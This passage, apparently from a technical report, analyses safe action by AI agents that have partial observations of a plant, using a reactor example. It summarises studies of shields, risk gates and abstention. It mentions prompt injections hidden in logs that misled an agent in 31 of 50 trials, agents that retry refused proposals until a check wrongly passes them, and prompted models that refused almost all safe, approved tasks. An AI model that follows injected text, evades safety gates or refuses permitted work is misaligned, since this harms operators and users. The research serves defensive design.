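Whether an observation is sufficient also depends on the size of the increase. Suppose the agent knows that no tube has lost more than half its cooling. The hottest possible tube is then at about 110 °C and warms twice as much as a healthy one. An increase that warms healthy tubes by less than 5 °C keeps even that tube below 120 °C, so the agent can safely make it without finding out whether a weak tube exists. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives a similar example, in which a team of agents may run 20 commands in total. A program that records only whether any runs are left can safely approve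 a request for one run, but not a request for five.

Moses (2016) proves in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. Knowing means that the condition is true in every situation that would look the same to the agent. One of Moses's examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse everyone, including a customer with a large balance.

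### When no action is safe in every state

Suppose two states look identical to the agent and have no safe action in common. A policy, which is any rule that turns observations into actions, must choose the same action in both states, so it acts unsafely in at least one of them.

Heng extends this argument to any number of states by showing that an always-safe policy exists exactly when, for every possible observation, all the states that could produce it share a safe action. If such a policy exists, the action it chooses for each observation must be safe in all of those states. Conversely, if every observation has a shared safe action, choosing one for each observation gives an always-safe policy. The underlying idea is old, and reinforcement learning researchers were already writing about "perceptual aliasing" in the early 1990s.

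Planning researchers call problems of this kind partially observable Markov decision processes. The next state depends on the current state and the action, but the agent sees only an observation, and it must decide in the same way after identical sequences of observations. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) includes an example with five positions in a row and a goal in the middle. The agent sees how far it is from the goal but not on which side, so it cannot know whether to step left or right. It can find out by taking a step and seeing whether the distance grows. A wrong step does little harm in this example, but the equivalent test in the reactor is to raise the feed, which is the dangerous action.

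Choosing at random helps only a little. If k states look identical and each needs a different action, the probabilities of choosing correctly in each state add up to at most 1, so in at least one state the agent is right no more than 1/k of the time. It can do better if some actions are safe in more than one state. Suppose one of three tubes is blocked and the agent may shut off any two. No pair is certain to include the blocked tube, but a pair chosen at random includes it two-thirds of the time.

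Longer reasoning does not make up for a missing fact, and neither does discussion among agents who all lack it. Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which several teams had changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting. Each log omitted the last event, so it fit three histories that ended in different current values. A language model named the right value in 12 to 17 tasks, close to the 13 expected by chance, even when it reasoned for longer, took a majority vote or worked with reviewers. The model was right in all 40 when given one more sentence stating the hidden event.

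Another query helps only if, whatever the answer, some action is safe in every state that remains possible. The missing fact may already be in the agent's history, but the agent then has to extract it. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tested this with 800 pairs of situations in Android apps. The two situations in each pair have the same screen and next action but a different hidden state, such as the contents of the clipboard. Two models had to predict the next screen.

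| What the models received | Pairs in which both predictions were right |
|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% |
| Full history of earlier screens and actions | 46–51% for the clipboard, 0–14% for other hidden states |
| The true hidden state | 84–100% |

The first result follows from the design of the test, since a model that makes the same prediction for identical inputs cannot be right about both. The second is more informative, because the history contained the evidence and the models mostly failed to use it. A separate small model trained to extract the hidden state from the history raised the average to about 80%. No such model could help in the mean-only reactor with identical tubes, because the history of the mean contains no information about individual tubes.

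### A limit on the probability of harm

The strict criterion can rule out almost every action. If the agent knows only that the mean is 80.3 °C and that no tube is below 75 °C, one tube could be at 605 °C, in which case even holding the feed is unsafe. The usual alternative is to accept a small probability of harm.

To apply such a limit, the agent needs a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done. The probability that an action causes harm is then

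P(harm) = sum over states of (probability of the state) × (probability that the action causes harm in that state)

The agent acts only if this value is below the limit. A limit of zero gives the strict criterion again, applied to every state the agent considers possible.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove how far a tolerance for error can compensate for poor observations. For the reactor, let α be the probability that the agent raises the feed when a tube is weak, and β the probability that it refuses when all tubes are healthy. Let δ be the total variation distance between the observations from the two plants, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the agent can never confuse them. Then

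α + β + δ ≥ 1

Because the agent decides from the observations alone, its probability of raising the feed can differ between the two plants by at most δ. That probability is 1 − β in the healthy plant and α in the weak one, so 1 − β is at most α + δ.

Suppose the agent is allowed to raise the feed in at most 0.1% of plants with a weak tube. If healthy plants have every tube at 80.3 °C, the mean has the same distribution in both kinds of plant, so δ is 0. The agent can then raise the feed in at most 0.1% of healthy plants too, however long it watches the mean.

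If healthy plants instead average exactly 80.0 °C, the weak tube shifts the mean by 0.6 of its standard deviation, as calculated earlier, and δ is 0.24 for a single reading. By the inequality, the agent could raise the feed in at most 24% of healthy plants. The best rule raises the feed only when the mean is unusually low, which happens in 0.6% of healthy plants. With a thermometer on every tube, an agent that checks the highest reading could raise the feed in about 83% of healthy plants at the same level of risk.

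An agent can also meet an overall success requirement while making individual decisions that are plainly wrong. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob must act together at least 95% of the times that Alice decides to act. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of being lost, and then acts whatever Bob replies. They succeed 99% of the time, which exceeds the requirement. But Alice sometimes acts after receiving the reply "No", when she is certain that Bob will not act.

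An agent could treat the reactor the same way. If 1% of plants have a weak tube, an agent that always raises the feed meets an overall limit of 2%, even if it sometimes raises the feed after seeing a reading of 110 °C. To prevent this, a designer should apply the limit to the agent's belief at each decision.

Zamir and Moses also show how the two kinds of limit are related. Under an independence condition that usually holds, the probability the agent assigns to an action being safe, averaged over the occasions when it acts, equals the fraction of those occasions on which the action is safe. So an agent that causes harm in 0.1% of its actions must have put the risk at no more than about 3% in at least 97% of them. This is a weaker assurance than a 0.1% limit on every action.

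### How many tubes to check

Suppose each of the hundred tubes independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hidden degradation that would make the feed increase unsafe. The chance that at least one is degraded is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.995%, or about 1%

The mean barely changes this estimate. If a degraded tube is 30 °C too hot and the agent knows the healthy mean, a reading of 80.3 °C raises the probability to about 1.2%, and a reading of 80.0 °C lowers it to about 0.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a mean reading of about 78.2 °C. A healthy plant produces a reading that low about once in 5,000 readings, and an agent that saw one should suspect some other problem.

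If the limit is 0.1%, the agent therefore has to check individual tubes. If it leaves m tubes unchecked and finds no fault in the others, the remaining risk is 1 − 0.9999ᵐ. This is just under 0.1% for m = 10, so the agent must check 90 of the 100 tubes. If the check misses one degraded tube in ten, the agent must check all 100.

Knowing which tubes are susceptible reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose ten tubes at the end of the coolant line account for 95% of the total risk. If those ten pass a reliable check, the other 90 together have a 0.05% chance of containing a degraded tube. That is within the limit, so ten checks are enough where 90 would otherwise be needed.

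### When the fault rate is wrong

The figure of 90 checks depends on the rate of 1 in 10,000 and on the assumption that tubes fail independently. The table shows the risk that remains after 90 tubes have passed if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| What is actually true | Chance that an unsafe tube remains |
|---|---|
| Independent faults, 1 in 10,000 per tube | 0.10% |
| The true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
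| The average rate is right, but only the ten unchecked tubes are susceptible | 1.0% |
| In 2% of plants, contaminated coolant raises every tube's risk to 1 in 100 | 0.18% |
| There is a 5% chance that the inspection instrument cannot detect this fault at all | 0.14% |

The third row shows that a fault rate can itself be a misleading average. If the ten unchecked tubes are the hardest to reach and the most poorly cooled, the clean results from the other 90 are almost no evidence of their condition. The Philadelphia elbow was a component of this kind.

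Shared causes do not always increase the risk. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 has a fault that degrades every tube. Each tube still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being degraded, but the chance that a plant contains any degraded tube is also only 1 in 10,000, and checking any one tube would reveal the problem. A shared cause increases the risk when it makes faults more common than the agent assumes, or when it affects the checks as well as the tubes.

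A rate this low is also hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent inspections, none of which found a degraded tube. A new plant has no such record, so its agent must use a rate from other plants, whose tubes may differ.

### Whether the agent reasons correctly

One could object that the agent in the running example does not reason correctly. It concludes from a mean of 80.3 °C that every tube is about 40 degrees below the limit, which does not follow. A careful reasoner would notice this and ask for more data.

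The objection is right that the conclusion also requires the premise that the tubes are alike. With that premise, the inference is valid. Whether the agent was justified in accepting the premise depends on what it knew about the plant. If it knew that tubes sometimes lose their cooling, it had good reason to doubt the premise, so it chose a poor model even though it reasoned correctly within it.

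No agent can avoid such premises altogether. Moses describes a network in which one computer must print the largest number held by any computer in it. If that computer receives the number 100 and knows that no number can exceed 100, it can print 100 at once. But if it thinks the network may include computers it has not heard of, it may have to keep waiting even after it has received every number in the network. What it knows depends on which possibilities its model includes. Similarly, an agent with readings from all hundred tubes still has to assume that the thermometers work and that the tubes will respond to the feed as expected.

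In learned systems, training may determine which model the agent uses before the agent starts to reason. Wang and colleagues point out that information can be sufficient for predicting reward without being sufficient for safety. A model trained to predict the reactor's output might represent a healthy plant and one with a weak tube in the same way, because their output is the same until the tube fails. An agent that plans with this model cannot take the difference into account, however carefully it reasons.

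The objection is weaker against an agent that takes full account of what it cannot see. An agent given the correct 1% probability of a weak tube and a limit of 2% will raise the feed, and about one plant in a hundred will lose a tube even though the agent ignored nothing. Another agent might have a limit of 0.1% and a fault rate that its designers reasonably believed but that is ten times too low. It will check 90 tubes, find nothing, and cause harm ten times as often as it expects. Better reasoning would prevent some accidents, especially those in which the agent never questioned whether the tubes were alike, but it would not prevent these two kinds, which result from an accepted risk and a wrong fault rate.

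### The cost of waiting

An agent that is unsure can hold the feed and wait, but waiting is also an action and must meet the same criteria. If the weak tube's cooling is stable, the tube stays at 110 °C at a constant feed, and waiting is safe. If its cooling is still deteriorating and it warms by 2 °C an hour, it reaches the limit in five hours. Holding the feed for one hour then passes the strict criterion, but holding it for six does not. The Tosco operators took longer to check their readings than was safe.

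Waiting has drawbacks even when it is safe. The disconnected cash machine protects the bank but turns away customers who have money. Suppose a ruptured tube would cost as much as 500 hours of the extra output is worth. With a 1% chance of a weak tube, raising the feed now has an expected cost of five hours' extra output, so a reliable check is worth waiting for if it takes less than about five hours. This comparison works for damage to equipment, but if people could die, a fixed limit on the probability of harm is easier to defend because it doesn't require putting a price on a life.

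Waiting reduces uncertainty only if the agent learns something new in the meantime, so an agent that has only the mean should also request a measurement that can tell the remaining states apart.

Sometimes no available action, including waiting, is safe in every remaining state. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to avoid or handle this situation. Engineers can design the plant so that the dangerous state cannot occur, for example by limiting how much cooling a tube can lose. They can give the agent an action that is safe in all the remaining states, such as a smaller increase in feed. Or they can provide a separate fallback, such as an automatic shutdown, that they have shown in advance to be safe. If the fallback is dangerous in some of those states, the agent can only choose the least harmful option.

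### Shields and risk gates

Several recent methods enforce such criteria with a separate program that can block an agent's actions. Each protects against harm only under particular assumptions about what the agent can observe.

Wan and colleagues propose a gate that lists the states it cannot rule out and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the agent proposes anything else, the fallback takes over. They prove that the probability of harm over a whole run is at most the probability that the true state is ever missing from the gate's list plus the probability that the safety design is flawed. This bound holds whatever program proposes the actions, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the safety analysis. The bound assumes that the agent cannot bypass the gate.

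They also warn against testing each proposal separately. Suppose a test wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time. If an agent submits 10 different unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With 50 proposals, it is 92%. This risk is realistic because language-model agents often try again after a refusal.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that builds the list of possible states from a neural network's estimates. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, provided that the calibration examples resemble those encountered in use. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

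In a test, a simulated robot standing in for an aeroplane had to follow the centreline of a taxiway using a camera. The shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. Demanding a higher probability that the set contained the true state reduced these failures further but also made the sets larger. The robot then got stuck more often, because no action was acceptable for every state in the set.

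The method's formal guarantee is weaker than its purpose suggests. Scarbro and colleagues prove an upper limit on the overall probability of failure only for agents that perceive their state perfectly, and leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work. Even with perfect perception, the limit is loose. The strictest setting they tested permits a 10% risk at each step, which allows a failure probability of up to 96% over 30 steps, although the actual probability may be much lower.

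Conformal prediction has a further weakness when faults are rare. If 1% of plants have a weak tube, a system that always predicts "healthy" is right for 99% of plants. It satisfies a 99% guarantee without including the weak tube among the possible states, and a shield based on it would permit the feed increase every time. Designers can avoid this by requiring a separate guarantee for plants with weak tubes, but they would need enough examples of such plants to calibrate it.

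A third method needs no list of states. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict from recent history how likely each possible action is to cause harm soon. The controller considers only actions whose predicted risk is below a limit. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. It can therefore always choose an action, but the risk of that action may exceed the limit.

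In a simulation of adults with diabetes, this controller kept blood sugar in the target range 82% of the time. A planner that maintained a belief state did so 74% of the time and took about nine times as long to run. But the controller let blood sugar fall too low 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for two other methods designed for safety. In a simulated navigation task, compared with a standard learning method, the controller reduced the penalty for safety violations by about two thirds but earned less than half the reward.

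The theory behind the risk gate assumes that old observations quickly lose their relevance, and the glucose controller looks back only 24 minutes. This matters for hidden faults because a reactor agent with the same window would not see a report from last Tuesday that a coolant channel was partly blocked.

The other assumption is in the definition of harm. For glucose control, Liu and colleagues define harm as a sensor reading below a safe level, which is reasonable when the sensor measures the quantity that matters. If a reactor's designers defined harm as a mean temperature above 120 °C, a risk model could predict that harm perfectly and still permit the increase that ruptures the weak tube, because the mean would reach only 90.4 °C.

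## Choosing measurements and checks before an agent acts

Engineers can look for gaps in an agent's data before the agent runs a plant. It helps to start from the agent's actions, because a gap that is harmless for one action can be dangerous for another. The search has four steps:

1. List the actions the agent can take, including how large each can be and including doing nothing.
2. For each action, list the local states that would make it unsafe.
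3. For each of those states, look for a safe state that would give the agent the same data.
4. If there is one, add a sensor, a query for data that already exist, a test, or a limit on the action.

The table does this for the hundred-tube reactor, where the agent receives only the mean temperature.

| Action | Local state that makes it unsafe | Visible in the mean? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
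| Cut the feed | none, as far as temperature goes | not needed | none |
| Hold the feed | a tube whose cooling is getting worse | no | a new reading from the tubes every hour, or else a cut in feed |
| Raise the feed by a third | a tube that has lost cooling | no | the highest tube temperature and the coolant temperature, or a smaller increase |
| Shut off one tube | the weak tube is a different one | no | a temperature for each tube |

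For the feed increase, two readings are enough. If the heat released in each tube rises by a fraction g, the hottest tube settles at

coolant + (1 + g) × (hottest tube − coolant)

With the coolant at 50 °C and the hottest tube at 110 °C, that tube stays at or below 120 °C if the increase is no more than a sixth. The agent doesn't need to know which tube is hottest or why. (A real reaction speeds up as it warms, so a designer would leave a margin.)

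A test helps only if the agent reads the result on an instrument that responds differently in the safe and unsafe states. Suppose the agent tests a 3% increase in the feed. The weak tube warms by 1.8 °C and the others by 0.9 °C, a difference that thermometers on the tubes could show after some averaging. The mean rises by 0.909 °C, but it would rise by exactly the same amount if all hundred tubes were at 80.3 °C, so an agent that sees only the mean can't use the trial to tell the two states apart.

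The second step is the hardest to get right, because nobody adds a sensor for a state that is not on the list. In 1973 the inspectors in Philadelphia would probably not have listed "one elbow made of the wrong steel". Records of failures at other plants and systematic methods such as STPA help.

### Placing the sensors

A reactor with 10,000 tubes is unlikely to have a thermometer in each, so someone has to choose where to put thermometers. Montanari and colleagues treat this as a set-cover problem, in which the task is to find the fewest sensor positions that together cover every target. They count a target as covered by a position if a chain of influences leads from the target to the variable measured there.

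The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Montanari and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the sensor position that covers the most uncovered targets until all are covered. For n targets, it uses at most about 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of sensors.

A chain of influences from a tube to a thermometer is too loose a criterion for the reactor. Neighbouring tubes exchange heat, so a single thermometer would count as covering all hundred, even though its reading would hardly change if the fault were far away. A designer could instead say that a position covers a tube if losing half the tube's cooling would shift the reading at that position by at least three standard deviations.

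Suppose that six tubes, A to F, are the likeliest to lose cooling, and that there are three places to put a thermometer.

| Position | Tubes it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, E |
| 3 | D, E, F |

The greedy algorithm picks position 2 first because it covers four tubes. It then adds position 1 to cover A and position 3 to cover F, for a total of three thermometers. Positions 1 and 3 alone would have covered all six tubes. In this case the designer can find the better answer by checking whether any chosen thermometer has become redundant, but this check doesn't always work.

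The extra thermometer at position 2 still has some value. With only positions 1 and 3, the agent may learn that A, B or C is weak but not which one. Position 2 separates A from B and C, and F from D and E. It also reduces the loss of coverage if another thermometer fails. For example, a failure at position 1 would leave only A uncovered, rather than A, B and C.

If the action depends on which tube is weak, the designer should cover each pair of states that require different actions, instead of covering single tubes. A sensor covers a pair if it would read differently in the two states. If the agent notes only which readings are high, thermometers at the three positions can't distinguish a weak B from a weak C, or a weak D from a weak E, so an agent that shuts off single tubes would need more thermometers.

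Estimating a few target variables can require far fewer sensors than estimating the whole state. In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues studied, recovering the whole state required sensors on 8% to 16% of the chemicals. When only 1% of the chemicals were targets, sensors on 0.17% to 0.24% of them all were enough. But using the fewest sensors makes the estimate rely more on the model. In a ten-variable example, one sensor was enough to recover the target, but the observer that computed the estimate needed seven internal variables. With a second sensor, it needed two. Relying more on the model matters for fault detection because a fault can make the model wrong.

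An agent can also check one sensor's readings against those of other sensors. Montanari and colleagues simulated an attack on a power grid with 118 nodes, in which the attacker replaced one sensor's data with a copy of a neighbouring node's. They built 100 observers, each using half of the sensors, to estimate what the suspect sensor should read. About a quarter of a second after the attack began, the estimates differed enough from the reported value to reveal the attack reliably. The method worked because the grid was still responding to a recent disturbance and its nodes strongly affect one another. The method would be less useful for a thermometer on a tube that barely warms the tubes around it.

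### Telemetry that reports its own gaps

Even with a good sensor, an agent that finds no record of a fault can't always tell whether there was no fault or the records were lost. Failed backups in the AI assistant that Wu documented went unnoticed for 60 days because of this ambiguity.

He and Yu propose a telemetry system that makes the difference explicit. Each program that produces telemetry numbers its records, signs them in batches and adds to each batch a digital fingerprint of the one before. A separate store regularly saves the latest record number. When an agent asks about some period, a verifier checks all of this and attaches one of four statuses to the answer:

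- **complete:** every record for the period is present and unaltered
- **gap:** records are missing from the middle
- **truncated:** records are missing from the end
- **tampered:** someone has altered the records

An empty answer marked "complete" means that the instruments recorded no such event. An empty answer marked "gap" leaves the matter open.

He and Yu tested this with 60 questions about whether a healthy service had also failed during an incident in a neighboring service. With conventional telemetry, agents wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time. With the new system, all 60 answers were correct. When the researchers deliberately dropped data in 30 further trials, the verifier reported a gap in 28 and truncation in 2. The agents used models from 2024, and newer ones might blame healthy services less often with conventional telemetry. But no model can distinguish a lost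 record from an event that never happened if the data look the same.

The guarantee covers only what the instruments recorded. Each installation has a profile listing the programs that report, the types of record they produce and the known blind spots. In the reactor with only a mean temperature, the agent could ask whether the mean had passed 120 °C and get the answer "no, complete". That answer would be true, but an individual tube could still be above 120 °C. A designer can list "no thermometers on individual tubes" as a blind spot only after noticing it. The inspection database in Philadelphia could have received a "complete" for every year it existed. The system also offers no protection if a program fails to report an event or if an attacker controls the machine it runs on.

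He and Yu also prove that no one can answer every question about a set of records from a summary alone, because different records can produce the same summary. Their system therefore keeps the full records and treats averages as derived data, labelled with the records they came from.

### Requesting data when it matters

Sending an agent all the available data instead of choosing measurements can hide the important part. In He and Yu's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed incidents with an F1 score of 0.867 when it searched standard structured logs, and 0.953 when a program supplied only the affected component's state, its recent changes and its neighbours. The formats also differed, so the shorter text may not explain the whole gain. Raw logs are also a security risk because they can contain text written by outsiders. Instructions that the researchers hid in the structured logs misled the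 agent in 31 of 50 trials, but in none when the system kept such text apart from the main records.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the operation of online services, recommend that agents request extra data only when it would help to decide between explanations. They also propose an observation ledger, in which the agent records for each request:

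- the explanation it tests
- how much information the agent expects to gain
- the period and the version of the source
- the cost
- whether the data came back complete

Investigators could then tell whether an agent had searched badly or the evidence did not exist. The survey reports no test of this proposal.

For example, suppose that one of the reactor's thermometers reads 110 °C, and that a hot tube and a broken thermometer are equally likely. The agent's uncertainty between these two explanations is one bit. It could make three requests:

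| Request | If the tube is hot | If the thermometer is broken | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same thermometer again | 110 °C | 110 °C | 0 bits |
| Read the neighbouring tubes | slightly high in 80% of cases | slightly high in 10% of cases | 0.4 bits |
| Fit a second, reliable thermometer | 110 °C | 80 °C | 1 bit |

The neighbours' temperatures are easy to obtain and informative, but they can't justify a feed increase, because even if they are normal there is still an 18% chance that the tube is hot. They would be useful for deciding how urgently to send a technician. The ledger should therefore also record which action the answer could permit, an item that Zhao and colleagues don't list.

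They also warn that components with many instruments can look more suspicious simply because they produce more evidence, so an agent's picture of the system should mark missing observations. In the reactor, a tube without a thermometer should appear as "unknown", because leaving it out would make it look healthy.

So far, few systems combine this kind of search with the power to act. Of the 22 language-model systems that the survey examined, 14 only gave advice, and 6 could choose what to inspect but could not change anything. The other two could make changes within fixed limits, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live service.

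### Pausing when something is missing

If the agent can't get the evidence it needs, it should hold off on the next action, say what is missing and move to a specific follow-up step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this informed abstention and give three reasons for it. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks the user for it. If the agent can't confirm the state of the system, it makes one limited check and, if that fails, hands over to a human. If nobody has approved an action with serious consequences, it asks for approval of that particular action. A possible weak tube is an example of the second reason.

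Common tests of agents discourage pausing to check. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that many benchmarks measure only the final result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked.

One study tested agents on 144 simulated tasks in personnel records and server operations under three conditions: no instruction to pause, an instruction to pause in the prompt, and a separate program that checked each action before it ran. In 120 hazardous tasks, something was missing and the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the safe tasks, it had everything it needed. For five of the seven models, the table shows the share of hazardous tasks stopped, followed by the share of safe tasks completed.

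| Model | No instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 71% | 78%, 79% | 90%, 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |

The instruction made some models refuse almost everything. GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe tasks, even though the user had approved them all. The separate program did better on both counts for most models, but two to six of the safe tasks were still not completed. In a plant, false refusals reduce output, and staff may start to bypass a check that keeps stopping them for no reason.

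The program can verify only what its designers tell it to. For each tool, they must specify the required details, whether the action needs approval and which parts of the system's state to confirm. If the entry for "raise the feed" lists only the mean temperature, the agent will pass the check and damage the weak tube. Designers can use the four-step search to write these entries.

### Rules for a proposed action

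Misra and colleagues put similar requirements for industrial plants into ADMITBench. Engineers write a profile of the plant that sets out its equipment, hazards, procedures and permitted actions. The agent submits each proposed action as a structured record, with its diagnosis, its evidence, the checks it has made and a fallback plan. The record has to pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and fits the plant's profile.
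2. The evidence exists, is current and agrees with the state of the plant.
3. The record addresses the relevant hazard or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The agent has the authority to take the action and has followed the procedure.
5. A simulation or a rule predicts no unacceptable physical consequences within a set period.

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't make up for missing evidence. The agent can't shorten the period in the fifth gate to leave out delayed harm. The agent's authority may shrink when the sensors become unreliable, but the agent can't expand it by claiming to need more. In one case about a distillation column, the agent lacks the authority to act and has to escalate.

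The first release has profiles for two plants, both written by the same project, and no results for any model. Misra and colleagues stress that a verdict depends on the quality of the profile. If the hundred-tube reactor's profile required only a recent mean temperature before a feed increase, the agent's evidence would pass the second gate.

### Five checks on a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared these gates with other checks in OperAItor, their simulated chemical plant. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the liquids in a ten-tray distillation column. The model has 113 variables, eight automatic controllers and 22 alarms. An agent can submit a plan of up to three commands, each of which can change a controller's target, change the feed, start a reserve pump or request an operation such as emergency cooling.

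Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, such as a stopped pump or a leaking drum, and ten combine two or three. Without an agent, 18 scenarios end in a plant stop. In those 18, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent can't succeed by doing nothing.

The researchers tried four language models with five ways of checking a plan:

- **No check:** the first plan that the plant's interface can carry out goes ahead.
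- **Judge:** a second call to the same language model reviews the plan.
- **Digital twin:** a copy of the simulation runs the plan for 30 minutes and compares it with doing nothing.
- **Fixed rules:** the plan has to pass the first four gates of ADMITBench.
- **Rules and simulation:** the plan has to pass all five gates.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
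|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the reduction in stops came from having an agent at all, with or without a check. The first three models had 7 stops without a check and 5 to 8 with one, compared with 18 when there was no agent. Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops could be chance.

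For Llama, the smallest model, the fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. The rules may have helped as much by guiding Llama as by blocking bad plans. In the four scenarios with one failed pump, Llama started the reserve pump within two and a half minutes when it had to fill in the record, but did nothing when there was no check.

Checks made more difference when the agent could act repeatedly. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times without a check, 11 with the judge, 6 with rules and simulation, and 5 with either the digital twin or the fixed rules. In one run without a check, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent.

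More information did not reliably prevent this mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra details about the controllers and the process in six scenarios that had gone wrong. In several trials, both models still proposed to pump more liquid out of a draining drum, although their input included the drum's level.

Better measurements might not have led to a safe outcome in the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, because no single action the researchers evaluated was enough. They did not evaluate combinations of actions.

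### Which checks add observations

The five checks differ in whether they bring in any new information about the plant.

| Check | What it examines | New observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | the data and diagnosis that the agent had | no |
| Fixed rules | the agent's record, compared with the plant's measurements | only if a rule demands a new reading |
| Digital twin in OperAItor | an exact copy of the plant's true state | yes, through the copy |
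| Digital twin of a real plant | a model that starts from the plant's sensor readings | no, only predictions |

A judge that receives only the reactor's mean temperature may detect that the agent has assumed all the tubes are alike, but it can't determine whether they are. Fixed rules can detect when an agent cites a reading nobody took, and they can require a reading from every tube if the rules' author thought to include that requirement.

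The digital twin in OperAItor started from the simulated plant's exact state, including every active fault, even if the sensors did not show it. Such a twin would include the reactor's weak tube, so a check against it would reject the feed increase. A real twin would have to estimate the state from the sensors. If it started from a mean of 80.3 °C and assumed identical tubes, the increase would pass the check. Even with the exact state, the twin in OperAItor did not clearly reduce the number of stops in the main comparison.

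Checks also take time. On average, GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds to decide without a check, 28 with the fixed rules and 118 with the digital twin. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, which ran on a local machine, took about 200 seconds with the fixed rules and 336 to 405 with a simulation. The simulated plant was paused while the models decided. Without the pause, these two models would have acted too late at their average speeds with either kind of simulation, because a failed reflux pump leaves only about 294 seconds before shutdown.

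### Independent trips

An independent safety trip has its own sensor and forces a protective action when a reading passes a limit, whatever the agent or the controllers are doing. OperAItor has eleven trips. For example, one stops the heating and opens the vents if the reactor's pressure reaches 4.0 bar, and another stops the plant at 4.35 bar. The agents can't change these limits. The trips use the plant's true state, so a biased sensor can affect the controllers without affecting the trips. A real plant can only approximate this with separate sensors.

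Most of the plant stops in the comparison were trips working as intended, so the counts measure lost production more than danger. A trip can still fail if the equipment it relies on is faulty. In some scenarios, a trip can signal the hydrogen vent to open fully when a fault has cut the vent's capacity to a fifth.

A trip also has to measure the right temperature. A limit of 120 °C on the reactor's mean temperature would not protect the weak tube. A trip set at 115 °C on the weak tube would act about 35 seconds after the feed increase, leaving 49 seconds to bring the feed back down before the tube passes 120 °C.

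More trips mean more false ones. Suppose ten vulnerable tubes each have one thermometer, and each thermometer fails with a high reading once in three years. A false trip would then stop the feed about every 110 days. Engineers often reduce false trips by fitting three sensors and requiring two to agree, much as Tosco's later controls required two high temperatures. If failures are independent and technicians replace a failed thermometer within a day, false trips on the ten tubes would fall to about one in 55 years, but the tubes would need thirty thermometers instead of ten.
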